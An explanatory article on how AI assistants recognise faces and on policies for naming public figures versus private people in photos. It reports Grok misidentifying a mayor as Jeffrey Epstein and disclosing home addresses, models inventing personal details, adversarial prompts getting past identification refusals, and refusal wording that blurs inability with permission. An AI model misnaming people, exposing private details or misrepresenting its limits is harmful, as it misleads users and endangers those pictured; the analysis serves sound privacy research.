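# Public figures and private individuals in AI rules on naming people in photos

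## How an AI model puts a name to a face

AI assistants that accept images can often name a well-known person from the face alone, but their providers disagree about whether they should. Some providers impose a blanket refusal, under which the assistant names no real person from the face, famous or not. Others grant a fame exemption, which lets the assistant name public figures but not private individuals. Before these assistants existed, some commercial services used a curated list, a fixed set of people they would name, chosen by stated criteria. Much of the dispute depends on what a system has to do with a face before it can produce a name.

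A user uploads a photograph of a public library's opening to an AI assistant and asks who the four people in it are. A United States senator is speaking at a lectern. Next to her stands a local television news presenter who is well known in town but little known elsewhere. A man behind them wears a badge with his full name on it, and a bystander has stopped at the edge of the frame to watch.

The assistant is usually a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Dedicated face-recognition software is older and works differently, and it is the clearest illustration of what naming a stranger involves.

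### Detection, verification and identification

Face detection establishes whether an image contains a face, and where. On the library photograph, a detector would only draw boxes around the four faces, which is enough for counting the people who pass through a building. Verification checks whether two images show the same person, or whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification determines who an unknown person is. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes verification as one-to-one matching and identification as one-to-many, since the software has to search a database of known people.

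Product names can obscure the distinction between one-to-one and one-to-many systems. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) classes the Traveler Verification Service, which US border officers use, as one-to-many despite its name, because it compares a live photograph of the traveller with a stored collection. According to the CRS report *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the system returns "match" or "no match", and an official checks the traveller's identity by hand after a "no match".

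### A dedicated system, step by step

The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the usual sequence. A detector finds the face, turns it upright and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 pixels a side. An image that small loses much of the fine detail a human examiner would use, such as pores and single hairs.

A neural network then converts the square into a face template, a list of numbers that software can compare with the list from another face. Developers train the network on labelled photographs of many people, from tens of thousands to tens of millions. It learns to produce similar lists for one person photographed in different light or at different ages, and dissimilar lists for different people. This gives it a general ability to tell faces apart, which works without the names of the people it will later encounter.

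Comparing two templates takes very little code. The software treats each as a vector, an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and measures how far apart the two lie. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. The National Academies warn against reading 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance that the faces belong to one person. Developers choose their own scales, one of which runs from 0 to 19,000, and no standard governs what a score means. A low score is also ambiguous, because a blurred photograph of the right person can score as low as a sharp one of somebody else.

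The system gets the name from a gallery, a set of named faces that it compares with the new face. Each entry links a template to a name, a place or a web address that somebody supplied at enrolment. In the simplest design, the software compares the new template with every entry and sorts the results. A faster design can search 12 million entries in a few tens of milliseconds. The leading algorithms of 2023 returned the correct entry in 99.9 per cent of searches of a gallery that size when the photos were police mugshots, which have controlled lighting and a subject facing the camera. Accuracy drops sharply without those conditions, which most snapshots lack.

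The last step is a threshold, the minimum score at which the system will report a match. Operators set it according to the false match rate, which is how often the system wrongly matches photos of two different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. In March 2026 Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported on a US government test of more than 350 one-to-one algorithms in which the default false match rate was one in a million. At that setting, a middling algorithm from the company Iris ID rejected about 1.1 per cent of pairs of photos showing the same person in one category of border photographs.

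Suppose the gallery holds the hundred serving senators. The system computes a template for each of the four faces in the library photograph. The senator's score clears the threshold, and the other three faces should return "no match". Whether they do depends heavily on the threshold, because false matches come mainly from people who are not in the gallery. Criminal investigators often search without a threshold. Their software always returns a ranked list of the closest candidates for an officer to review, so a search for the bystander in this gallery would return the senators he most resembles.

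Whoever fills the gallery therefore decides who can be named. Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to the police, built its product on published research that anyone could use. "What set Clearview apart is the database," the reporter Kashmir Hill said in Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*, from 2023, when the company claimed 30 billion images. Google Photos groups faces only within one user's library. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026), a study of political images on Instagram, used a tiny gallery of portraits of the leading candidates and compared each image only with the front-runner of the party concerned. This turned identification into something close to verification and made the system faster and more accurate.

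### Names without a gallery

When the same researchers asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to name the person in a picture, it usually declined. Such a model might well have been able to name the person, even though it contains no database of faces and nobody had registered the candidates' faces with it. It learns names the same way it learns the word "bicycle", from pictures on the web and the text beside them.

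CLIP, an earlier model from OpenAI, shows the mechanism in its simplest form. One network turns images into vectors, and another does the same for text. Training on about 400 million captioned images moves each picture's vector closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. If hundreds of the training images show a senator and have her name in the caption, pictures of her and captions naming her end up with similar vectors. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares its vector with those of a set of candidate captions and picks the closest.

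*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) tested how many captioned photos CLIP models need to learn a person's name. The researchers gave the models a thousand possible names for each person, using up to 30 photographs and 21 phrasings, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. They counted a success if the model chose the right name most often for at least one phrasing. One model, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, correctly named three in five of the people who appeared in 25 to 50 training images. For a controlled test, the researchers used a set of 2.8 million pairs whose makers had replaced names in the captions with words like "actor", then added named pictures of chosen people. With ten pictures per person, the models named about two in three people correctly; with only one, one model named about a quarter. Success rose with the number of pictures,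 steeply at first and then more slowly.

These figures overstate how well an assistant can name someone from one snapshot without a list of options. They also concern actors, since Hintersdorf and colleagues avoided private individuals on principle. But the results depend on how many captioned pictures of a person there are, which is only loosely tied to fame, so the local presenter may well have fifty.

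A full vision-language model passes the image through a language model, where researchers can observe the name forming. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) decoded the internal state of Google's Gemma3-12B layer by layer while it processed a photograph of the singer Jungkook. Up to about layer 30, the decoded words were unrelated to the picture. Around layer 34, the top word became "Jungkook", and in the deepest layers it changed to "BTS", the name of his group. The model thus uses the name to reach everything else it has stored about the person.

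The best measurement of the link with fame comes from image generators, which produce a face from a name rather than a name from a face. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) took 1,269 names from English Wikipedia, ranging from celebrities to people whose pages get few views, and had four image generators draw each person four times. They then used face templates to compare the drawings with a real photograph. Likeness rose with the logarithm of the person's page views, with a correlation of r = 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the generator, so page views account for roughly 13 to 28 per cent of the variation (r²). For the least-viewed tenth of the names, the images were almost indistinguishable from those generated for invented names.

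Fame predicts memorisation only loosely. The generators also differed: two models from the SDXL family produced a recognisable likeness of the actress Casey Wilson, while two from the Flux family drew somebody else. Models that read images probably show a similar pattern, since both kinds learn from captions, but this is still an open question. Most people in the sample are white (938 of the 1,269), and the face templates used to score likeness work less well for some groups than for others.

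Vision-language models are also rather poor at matching faces. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) found that their image networks can compare faces without being trained to do so, but on the hardest test, which used a 40-year protocol, the best of them accepted only 21 per cent of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 per cent. In *Parametric Multimodal User Memory*, Li and Shi (2026) tested a vision-language model on matching 20 people across different ages. It was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for a dedicated face network. They therefore combined the two, so that the vision-language model works out which person in the picture the user means, the dedicated network computes a template of the face, and the assistant stores the template for next time. This gives the assistant a gallery, to which it can add people without retraining.

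A model can even name someone without using the face. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced the public figure's face in 132 famous photographs with a synthetic one and asked models who was in the picture. The models still gave the original person's name in up to 72.7 per cent of responses, because they had recognised the photograph. A model has no such memory of a new snapshot from a library opening, but it can use contextual cues, meaning evidence of identity other than the face, such as a lectern with a state seal or a name badge. To name the man wearing the badge, the assistant only has to read it.

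### "Cannot name" and "will not name"

An assistant that doesn't name the person in a photo may be unable to recognise them, or may have been trained to withhold the name. InternVL3.5-14B was unable to recognise most of the famous people it was tested on. Shahgir and colleagues showed it four generated pictures of each of 21 celebrities. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time, Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four pictures, and the other 18 never. It rarely answered that it could not identify someone, and it misidentified Lionel Messi twice as Ronaldo and once as the actor Chris Hemsworth. A smaller model from another family, Qwen3VL-4B, recognised 11 of the 14 East Asian celebrities in the set, none of whom InternVL had named, so the pictures did not cause the failures.

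GPT-4V, the image-reading version of GPT-4, could identify people but was trained to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes tests on photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and, as stand-ins for less public people, employees. OpenAI first measured how well the model could identify people and then trained it to refuse. In OpenAI's internal tests, the trained model refused more than 98 per cent of requests to identify someone, and its accuracy at naming people fell to zero. It also refused to say whether two uploaded pictures showed the same person.

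A model trained not to name a person and a model that never learned the person's name can give the same reply. For Jackie Chan, InternVL replied three times that it could not identify the person, much as a model trained to refuse would. The difference matters for any rule about fame, because a provider can lift a refusal for senators by changing the training, but a policy change cannot supply a name the model never learned.

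### Where a rule can act

A provider can blur faces before the image reaches the model. This requires only face detection, with no need for a template or a name. However, a face detector cannot distinguish the senator from the other three people in the library, so all four faces are blurred. Blurring also leaves the badge and the lectern visible, and the results of Bao and colleagues suggest that a model might still name the person in a famous photograph when the face is hidden.

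The second place to intervene is the model itself. Refusal training like OpenAI's changes the model's answers but may well leave the association between face and name intact. Removing names from the captions before training, as was done for the 2.8-million-pair set, is meant to prevent that association from forming. The model would then be unable to name either the senator or the bystander, rather than just refusing to.

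Finally, a filter can check the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI already ran automatic classifiers over the text going into and out of GPT-4V, for other kinds of abuse, alongside the trained refusals. Filtering names is harder because the badge-wearer's name looks the same in the answer whether the model read it or recognised his face, so the filter needs information about where the name came from. An answer can also identify someone without naming them. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) tested models with questions such as "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?", which a model can answer only if it first identifies the subject. A user who asks which state the woman at the lectern represents will get an answer with no personal name in it, and can then find her name in a list of senators.

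## The case for naming no one

Under a blanket refusal, the assistant may describe both the senator at the library opening and the bystander, but it names neither. OpenAI published this rule for its image-reading models in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, still had it in its documentation in November 2026. Supporters of the rule can accept that a senator's identity is public, because their case rests mainly on the problems that arise when a company starts making exceptions.

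### How OpenAI arrived at the rule

GPT-4 learned to recognise faces from its training data. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in July 2023 that this was not a surprise. She said the model could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not his employees. Clearview AI and PimEyes, a search engine for faces, cover far more people.

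The untreated model could therefore name mainly famous people, because it had never learned most people's names. OpenAI was still unwilling to release it that way. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, had been testing the model through Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. The app stopped giving him information about faces and cited privacy as the reason for obscuring them. Microsoft did something similar in its Bing chatbot, which used the same technology. Some users who uploaded pictures got the message "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat". Microsoft declined to share technical details.

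Blurring a face to withhold a name also hides the person's expression and everything else the face shows from the assistant. OpenAI was considering one less drastic option, which was to copy a Google tool that recognised celebrities and let well-known people opt out.

By 25 September 2023, OpenAI had decided that GPT-4V should refuse to identify people in photos. That day it published the GPT-4V system card, its report on the model's safety tests. The system card gives a refusal rate of more than 98 per cent for celebrities, politicians, "semi-private" people and private individuals together, with no separate figure for the famous. OpenAI measured accuracy by having the model pick the right answer from five options, so random guessing would have scored about 20 per cent. The trained model scored zero because it refused to choose, so the score doesn't show whether it could have identified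 the people.

The new rule was less restrictive than the blur. After blind testers pressed for descriptions of people, OpenAI said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone. It cited privacy, laws on analysing faces and the risk of biased output as reasons for caution. It presented the ban on names as provisional and hoped "someday" to let blind and low-vision people identify others as sighted people do.

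Microsoft wrote a stricter version into its contracts. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*, the terms of Azure OpenAI Service, which gives Microsoft's customers access to OpenAI's models, once barred all users from using media that showed people's faces to identify them or verify their identities. In May 2024, Microsoft revised the terms to explicitly ban facial recognition by or for US police departments. Such terms bind the customer, who may break them unnoticed, whereas refusal training affects how the model answers.

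### What the companies have published since

OpenAI stated in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini that it trains its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, to refuse requests to identify a person from an image. On ordinary requests, o3, o4-mini and the older o1 all scored a perfect 1.00. On adversarial requests, which try to get around the refusal, o1 scored 0.77, o4-mini 0.88 and o3 0.95.

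If the score is the share of requests that the model handled correctly, o1 failed in about 23 of every 100 adversarial attempts and o3 in about five. This is a large improvement within one family of models, though the smaller o4-mini still failed more than twice as often as o3. Because OpenAI did not report how many prompts it used or how often a failure produced the right name, the scores are poor evidence of how many people the failures exposed, though they are good evidence of whether the models refused.

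Person identification then disappeared from the published image tests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), from July, introduced a new set covering hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. OpenAI ran the same set on GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, used it again. Neither its vision section nor the later one for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna gives a score for naming people.

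The April 2025 card thus appears to be the last document in which OpenAI plainly stated the rule. A newer statement may exist, because *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of such documents, lists several later cards and addenda, including one for GPT-6.1 Terra. A missing score also does not show that OpenAI has dropped the refusal. Developers often retire tests that their models always pass, and all three models had passed every time on ordinary requests. However, the adversarial half of the test was more useful, and scores there still had room to improve.

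OpenAI continued to test privacy in other ways. The card for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user, states that the agent should not look up or infer personal data that people strongly expect to stay private. OpenAI reported that the agent correctly refused 98.5 per cent of privacy-invasive tasks. That test covers finding information about a person rather than identifying someone from their face.

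The company's rules for users leave the same gap. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. They also forbid profiling people or distributing their private information without authorisation. A user who asks once who is speaking at the library has done none of these things. The policies do ban circumventing OpenAI's safeguards, so tricking a model out of a refusal would break them.

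Ordinary users would struggle to find out about the rule. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* listed ten limitations, including upside-down text, chess positions and panoramic photographs, but none concerned naming people.

Anthropic's *Vision* guide for developers who send images to Claude states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". The guide makes no exception for public figures and refers developers to the company's usage policy. Unlike OpenAI's cards from 2023 and 2025, it doesn't give a reason for the rule or a number for how reliably Claude follows it.

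### Nobody has to decide who is famous

A local television presenter photographed at the library is a hard case for any rule that lets an AI name famous people. A provider with such a rule must decide whether she counts as a public figure, and its answer may change when she retires. A bystander's status may also change after they appear in a video that millions of people watch. A provider that refuses to name anyone doesn't have to make these decisions.

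In a thread on OpenAI's user forum called *Person identification evaluations*, a contributor complained that GPT-4V would not name prominent public figures, even dead ones. A respondent asked, "Where does one draw the line at who is a prominent public figure?" and who would be responsible for drawing it. The respondent thought it simplest and most effective to identify nobody. Somebody also posted ChatGPT's suggestions for relaxing the rule, which included a committee or ethics board, public consultation and periodic review of the definition. None of this is OpenAI policy, but the suggestions give a fair idea of the administrative work that a blanket refusal avoids.

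An assistant would also have to apply the committee's definition alone, within seconds and usually from a single picture. The *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave, includes default answers that a model could in theory derive from broader principles. OpenAI (2025) explains that working them out on the fly is impractical and makes behaviour less predictable. A model that weighs each stranger's fame is also working out its answers on the fly.

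Google's opt-out shifts some of the provider's work to the people in the pictures. A presenter who would rather stay unnamed has to discover that the assistant recognises her, then find and use the opt-out procedure. A blanket refusal protects her even if she does nothing and doesn't know the assistant exists.

The difficulty of judging fame is a strong argument against a broad exemption but a much weaker argument against a narrow one. A provider could exempt only the clearest cases, such as heads of government and members of national legislatures, and leave the presenter unnamed. People would still dispute borderline cases, such as former ministers, but a mistake there would do little harm.

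### The rule is easy to test

Suppose a tester has 1,000 photographs, half of public figures and half of private people. Under a blanket refusal rule, the AI should name no one in either group, so the tester can count the names it gives and report one number for the whole set.

Under a fame exemption, the tester must first classify each person correctly as public or private, then measure two kinds of error: naming private people and withholding the names of public figures. Training that reduces one will often increase the other. A single overall accuracy score could also mislead. If a model makes 20 errors in a test of 1,000 people, half of them private, it is 98 per cent correct, but if all 20 errors involve private people, it has exposed 4 per cent of them.

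Finding suitable private people is harder still. OpenAI used photographs of employees, and Agarwal had said that the model could not recognise staff other than Altman. This hardly matters when testing a blanket refusal, since the model only has to decline. But the same photographs would be nearly worthless for testing a fame exemption, because a model that cannot recognise an employee passes whether or not it has learned to protect private people. A proper test would need private individuals the model can recognise, and a researcher can find them only by getting the model to name private individuals.

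Testing a blanket refusal is more complicated if the rule covers only names that come from the face, because a grader must not count it as a failure when the assistant reads a speaker's name from his badge. Testers can avoid the problem by using photographs without writing or famous settings, but users upload many pictures that have both.

Easy testing benefits the public only if somebody publishes the results. OpenAI published results in 2023 and April 2025. For the models that people use now, neither OpenAI's recent vision tests nor Anthropic's guide gives a comparable figure, so outsiders would have to run the test themselves, though they could do so at little expense.

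### Legal risk and wrong names

OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the three goals of the *Model Spec*, since such harm could threaten its "license to operate". Biometric Update's 2023 article *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* linked the company's reluctance to release face recognition to laws in some jurisdictions that require consent to use biometric data. The New York Times article gave Illinois and Europe as examples, and added that a public release would have stretched what US technology companies generally considered acceptable.

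Refusing to name anyone reduces the number of people with a reason to complain. It may not remove all legal risk, since biometric law can also cover what a system does with a face before it answers. Legal risk also gives the company a reason to refuse, but that reason has moral weight only to the extent that the laws protect people who deserve protection, which is easier to argue for a bystander than for a senator.

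The argument from error applies to both of them. Agarwal warned that the model might invent a name for someone "on the threshold of being famous", and said that a picture of one well-known technology executive might produce the name of another. The library's presenter fits the first description. A model trained on a handful of captioned pictures of her might name her correctly, or it might give the name of a better-known woman with similar hair. The user asked because he did not know who she was, so he is unlikely to notice the mistake.

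Naming the wrong person in a photo also attaches the wrong biography to the person shown. The o3 card reports OpenAI's text-only tests of publicly available facts about people, in which o3 gave false answers to 33 per cent of the questions and o4-mini to 48 per cent, both without web access. Three months later, OpenAI reported 2.4 per cent for a version of o3 that could browse. Search has therefore removed most of the false facts about a correctly named person, but it cannot correct a misidentification, because searching the wrong name returns accurate information about somebody else. If the photo shows a protest or an arrest, that other person is now linked to it. OpenAI lists inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person, amplified through social media, among the risks that the *Model Spec* is meant to reduce.

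A model that names nobody cannot misidentify anyone, as long as it keeps refusing. This is probably the best argument for the rule, because it does not depend on a particular view of privacy. Its strength depends on how often current models would get famous faces wrong. If the error rate for heads of government were negligible, the argument would still justify refusing to name a presenter, but not a president.

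### What the rule costs

The rule's most obvious drawback is that it withholds names almost everybody knows. A user who uploads an official portrait of Barack Obama gets the same refusal as one who uploads a picture of a neighbour. So does a student with an unlabelled photograph of a long-dead statesman, as the forum contributor complained. Obama's portrait is meant to show people what he looks like, and it is hard to find anyone the refusal protects. The loss is often small for sighted users, who can identify a famous face in seconds with a reverse image search, but blind users lose more, as they told OpenAI during testing.

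Defenders can accept all this and still prefer the rule, because they think a few million pointless refusals to name presidents are acceptable if the AI never names a stranger it shouldn't. The two are hard to compare because the refusals are frequent and do little harm, while the harms from naming strangers are rare and sometimes severe, and no provider has published an estimate of either.

OpenAI has moved away from all-or-nothing refusals in other fields. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced "safe-completions", a training method that judges whether the answer is safe instead of sorting requests into allowed and forbidden. OpenAI objected that plain refusals are brittle when the user's intent is unclear, as it is with "Who is this?", which an admirer and a stalker would both ask. Judging only the answer tends to support an exemption for famous people, because naming a senator is harmless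 while naming a bystander may not be. A defender of the blanket rule can reply that the method also allows partial help. The assistant can say that a woman in a blue jacket is speaking at a lectern with a state seal on it, without naming her.

Honesty is also a problem, because an assistant that replies "I can't identify people in photos" doesn't tell the user whether it lacks the ability or, like GPT-4V, the permission. Anthropic's sentence uses both "cannot be used to" and "refuses to", and it appears in a list of limitations next to Claude's trouble with counting small objects, which really is a lack of ability.

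The ambiguity can mislead people. Someone deciding whether to post a picture of a friend may conclude that AI models cannot recognise faces, when in fact one company has told its model not to name people from their faces. The ambiguity also fits badly with OpenAI's own standards. The *Model Spec* commits OpenAI to being open with users of its consumer products about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, and the GPT-5 card counts it as deception when a reply misrepresents the model's internal reasoning. In everyday English "I can't" often means "I'm not allowed to", as when a bank clerk can't discuss another customer's account, so the phrase need not be a lie. But few users know what a model can tell from a face, whereas people do know that the clerk can see the account.

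Better wording would fix most of this without changing the rule, but the wording has to be the same for every picture. If the assistant said "I know who this is but won't say" for the senator and "I don't know" for the bystander, it would reveal who is famous, and an inquisitive user could then narrow down the famous person's identity. A general statement such as "I don't name people from their faces" is honest in both cases and reveals nothing about either person.

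The hardest objection to answer is that a rule against naming anyone is inconsistent. The *Model Spec* already distinguishes public figures from private individuals when an assistant gives out information about people in text, so OpenAI expects its models to judge routinely who is public. If a model can be trusted to decide that a senator is a public figure when a user types her name, it is fair to ask why it cannot do so when the user uploads her picture.

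A user who types a name already knows whom he is asking about, and the assistant can check that person's public role before it answers. A user who uploads a photo of a face may lack only the name, which will let him find out the rest. If the assistant mistakes a private person for a public figure when answering a question about a name, it reveals too much about someone the user could already look up. The same mistake with a photo can tell a man who the woman on his train was. That risk is a good reason to require more certainty before naming anyone from a photo, but it doesn't explain why an assistant should never name a sitting senator at a lectern, however certain it is.

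## The case for naming anyone the model knows to be famous

Under a fame exemption, the assistant names a senator speaking at a library but not a bystander in the same photo. Providers rarely write this rule down. Several release models that answer when they recognise someone, and most private people stay unnamed because the models have never learned their faces.

### Six models and four pictures

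In July 2025 Max Woolf, a data scientist, was building software to describe, tag and search images, and he wanted it to list any famous people in them. He gave three chat apps a photograph of Barack Obama from the 2008 presidential campaign and asked who the person was. ChatGPT and Claude did not name Obama, but Google's Gemini did.

Woolf then sent four images to six models and told them to identify every notable person and return only the names, from left to right. The images were the Obama photograph, Woolf's own profile picture, a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan in Prague, and a poster for the film *The Fantastic Four: First Steps* that shows four actors in costume.

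| Model | Obama | Woolf | Zuckerberg and Chan | Film poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Declined | Declined | Declined | Declined |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Described the scene | Described him | Described the scene | Named the film but no actors |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Correct | "No notable people" | Both correct | All four correct |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Correct | "No notable people" | Right names, wrong order | Mostly the cast of an older film |
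| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral AI) | Correct | Said it can't identify people | Zuckerberg correct, Chan wrong | Five names, all wrong |
| Qwen 2.5-VL (Alibaba) | Correct | No notable people | Both correct | Characters instead of actors |

The poster was the hardest test. The studio released it in April 2025, three months after Gemini's training data ended, so Gemini cannot have memorised the poster along with its caption. It may have recognised the actors from other pictures, or recognised the film and recalled the cast, which the studio had announced a year earlier. Llama and Mistral clearly did something like the latter, but picked the wrong *Fantastic Four* films. Mistral had also mistaken Chan for Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive who looks nothing like her but often appears in photographs with Zuckerberg.

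After trying more images, Woolf put Gemini's accuracy on public figures at over 90 per cent, which he called a rough estimate. He could not publish the additional images for copyright reasons. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic could also recognise the famous faces.

Only one of the four pictures, a portrait of Woolf himself, showed someone who wasn't famous. He had used it online since 2018, and it comes up when people search for his name, so a model that could recognise him at all would probably recognise him in this picture. Gemini, Llama and Qwen identified nobody notable in it. Woolf concluded that too few captioned pictures of him exist for a model to learn his face, which is probably right. However, he had asked the models to identify only notable people. A model that recognised him but didn't class him as notable would have given the same answer, so the test doesn't show what these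 models do when they recognise a private person.

### What the providers do now

Gemini was still naming people a generation later. In *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), a paper on measuring whether software has hidden someone in a picture, the researchers obscured an image that included the actor Leonardo DiCaprio and asked Gemini 3 Pro to identify the people in it. Gemini did not refuse, but it wrongly named them as the politician Nigel Farage and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and it gave different names when asked again. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Gemini 4, the current generation.

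Google's written rules allow for this behaviour but don't describe it. The *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list kinds of output that Gemini should avoid, such as instructions for self-harm, gratuitous gore and harassment, but not naming a person in a photo. The *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids using biometrics without legally required consent, or tracking people without their consent. Neither document distinguishes public figures from private individuals, so outsiders can infer an exemption for famous people only from what Gemini does.

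Grok, the assistant on the social network X, is similar. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, bans stalking, doxing (exposing someone's private details) and violations of privacy. Its examples of privacy violations are sexualised images of real people, deceptive impersonation and defamatory depictions. A user who asks Grok to name the person in a photograph has done none of these things.

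Grok also volunteers names. In February 2026, a user on X showed it headshots of two men and asked how likely they were to be related. Grok replied that they seemed to be the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Futurism's *Grok's Analysis of Whether Mamdani Is Related to Epstein*. The first man was Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, as Grok acknowledged when the user pressed it. Futurism also reported that Grok had disclosed the home addresses of celebrities and of people who were not public figures. If an assistant names a stranger and also gives out addresses, the user may need only one more question to find the stranger's home.

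Meta announced the opposite policy for its own assistant. Meta's *Connect 2024* (2024) says the company tuned the assistant to detect requests to identify someone in an uploaded image and added a filter to catch answers that identified the person anyway. The announcement makes no exception for famous people. Meta also offered outside developers a separate safety filter. The filter's documentation, *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, says Meta trained it to class an answer as unsafe if it identifies a real person from any visual clue.

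Yet Llama 4 Scout, whose weights Meta lets anyone download, named Obama and Zuckerberg in Woolf's test. Meta's promise covered only the assistant in its own apps, and a developer who runs Llama elsewhere can leave the filter out. The same is true of other open-weight models such as Qwen. Even if a provider trains the model to refuse, whoever downloads the weights can train the refusal out. Woolf did not test Kimi, the open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it remains unclear whether they name people in photos.

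It is also unclear whether Meta's 2024 policy still holds, because it predates Muse, the company's current family of models. *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (Campbell, 2026) reports that journalists found the code in the Meta AI app, and that Meta had earlier explored face recognition for its smart glasses. Unreleased code shows that engineers worked on a feature, but it is weak evidence of what the company will permit.

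Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* explains that the company compares faces in suspicious advertisements with those of public figures, to catch scammers who use a celebrity's picture as bait. So Meta is willing to decide who counts as a public figure when the aim is to protect that person.

### Why a senator's face is different

A senator prints her face on posters so that voters will connect it with her name and her record. If she appears in a photograph of a lobbyist's party, voters have a legitimate interest in knowing she was there, and that interest may be greatest when she would prefer them not to know. A blanket refusal to name people in photos protects her from scrutiny that comes with the office. The bystander at the library never sought public recognition and holds no power that others need to watch.

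This argument supports naming famous people in their public roles, but not everywhere they appear. Naming a senator in a photograph of a hospital waiting room would reveal something about her health, and her office gives strangers much less claim to know about that than about her public work. An exemption based only on who the person is would treat this photograph the same as one of her at work. A careful exemption would also consider the setting, although this would require a harder judgement from the model.

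Supporters can also point out that search tools such as Google Lens already match famous faces to names. If a user can learn a senator's name in seconds by opening another tab, the assistant's refusal does little to protect the senator.

The argument that names are already available elsewhere is persuasive for senators, but it would also support naming many private people, because services such as PimEyes find them too. Availability therefore cannot by itself justify an exemption limited to famous people. The argument from public roles has to set that limit, and the existence of search engines then shows that naming people within it does little additional harm.

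Naming famous people is most useful for large collections of pictures with few captions. Suppose a newspaper holds 100,000 unlabelled prints from the 1970s. If an assistant named the politicians and film stars in them, a historian could search the collection for a minister's visits to a particular town. An assistant that refuses to name anyone leaves the archivist to find other software or go through the prints by hand. A student looking at a single photograph of a treaty ceremony also needs names, since much of what the picture can teach depends on who is at the table.

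Woolf wanted names for this sort of work and thought Gemini was accurate enough for it. At 90 per cent accuracy, and with one famous person in each print, the archive would have as many as 10,000 wrong or missing names. An archivist can accept that if the catalogue marks the names as suggestions and somebody checks the important ones, but a student who asks about a single picture has no such safeguards.

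### Whether ignorance protects private people

These benefits would not persuade a defender of the blanket refusal if the assistant also named bystanders. Supporters of naming usually reply that it can't, because models learn names from captioned pictures and most people appear in too few of them.

Like a blanket refusal, this protection requires no opt-out and no decision about who is famous. It is also harder to defeat than a trained refusal, since no prompt can extract a name that the model never learned.

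*PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues, 2026) tests how models treat people with different amounts of material about them online. It uses 200 faces in four groups of 50. The top two groups come from a list of 100 real people, ranked by the number of Google results for their names and split in half. The upper half contains globally known figures, and the lower half includes regional celebrities and academics. The third group consists of real people whose pictures had few or no matches in a Google Lens search. The faces in the last group are computer-generated.

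The researchers asked 18 open-weight models for 20 personal attributes of each face, ranging from name, age and eye colour to home address, passport number and bank details. They put 4,000 questions to each model and ran each question three times. They measured the refusal rate with three automatic judges, which agreed with human graders 92 per cent of the time on average. They also measured disclosure, the share of non-refusals that contained personal information.

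| Online visibility | Refusal rate | Disclosure among non-refusals | Correct answers in a sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60.6% | 9.10% | 7 |
| Medium | 62.4% | 8.86% | 2 |
| Low | 69.0% | 5.34% | 0 |
| None (generated faces) | 66.4% | 6.46% | 0 |

On average, the models were more guarded about obscure people. The difference was larger for names alone, where they refused 47 per cent of requests about the most visible group and 76 per cent of those about the low-visibility group. Nobody had given them a rule about fame for the test, so the difference came from their training.

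The models behind these averages differed widely. Google's Gemma 3 4B refused 30 per cent of questions about the most visible people and 56 per cent about the least visible real ones, which looks like an unwritten exemption for fame. Meta's Llama 3.2 11B treated the two groups almost alike, refusing 89 and 87 per cent respectively. LLaVA 1.5 7B, an older research model, refused only about a third of the time in every group, and its disclosure rate was about 26 per cent whether the face belonged to a film star or to no real person.

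LLaVA could be counted as disclosing information about people who don't exist because the measure includes anything that looks like personal information, true or false. Across all the models, disclosure was slightly higher for generated faces than for real people with little online presence. A model that doesn't know who someone is may therefore invent an answer instead of declining to give one, and an invented name may belong to a real person.

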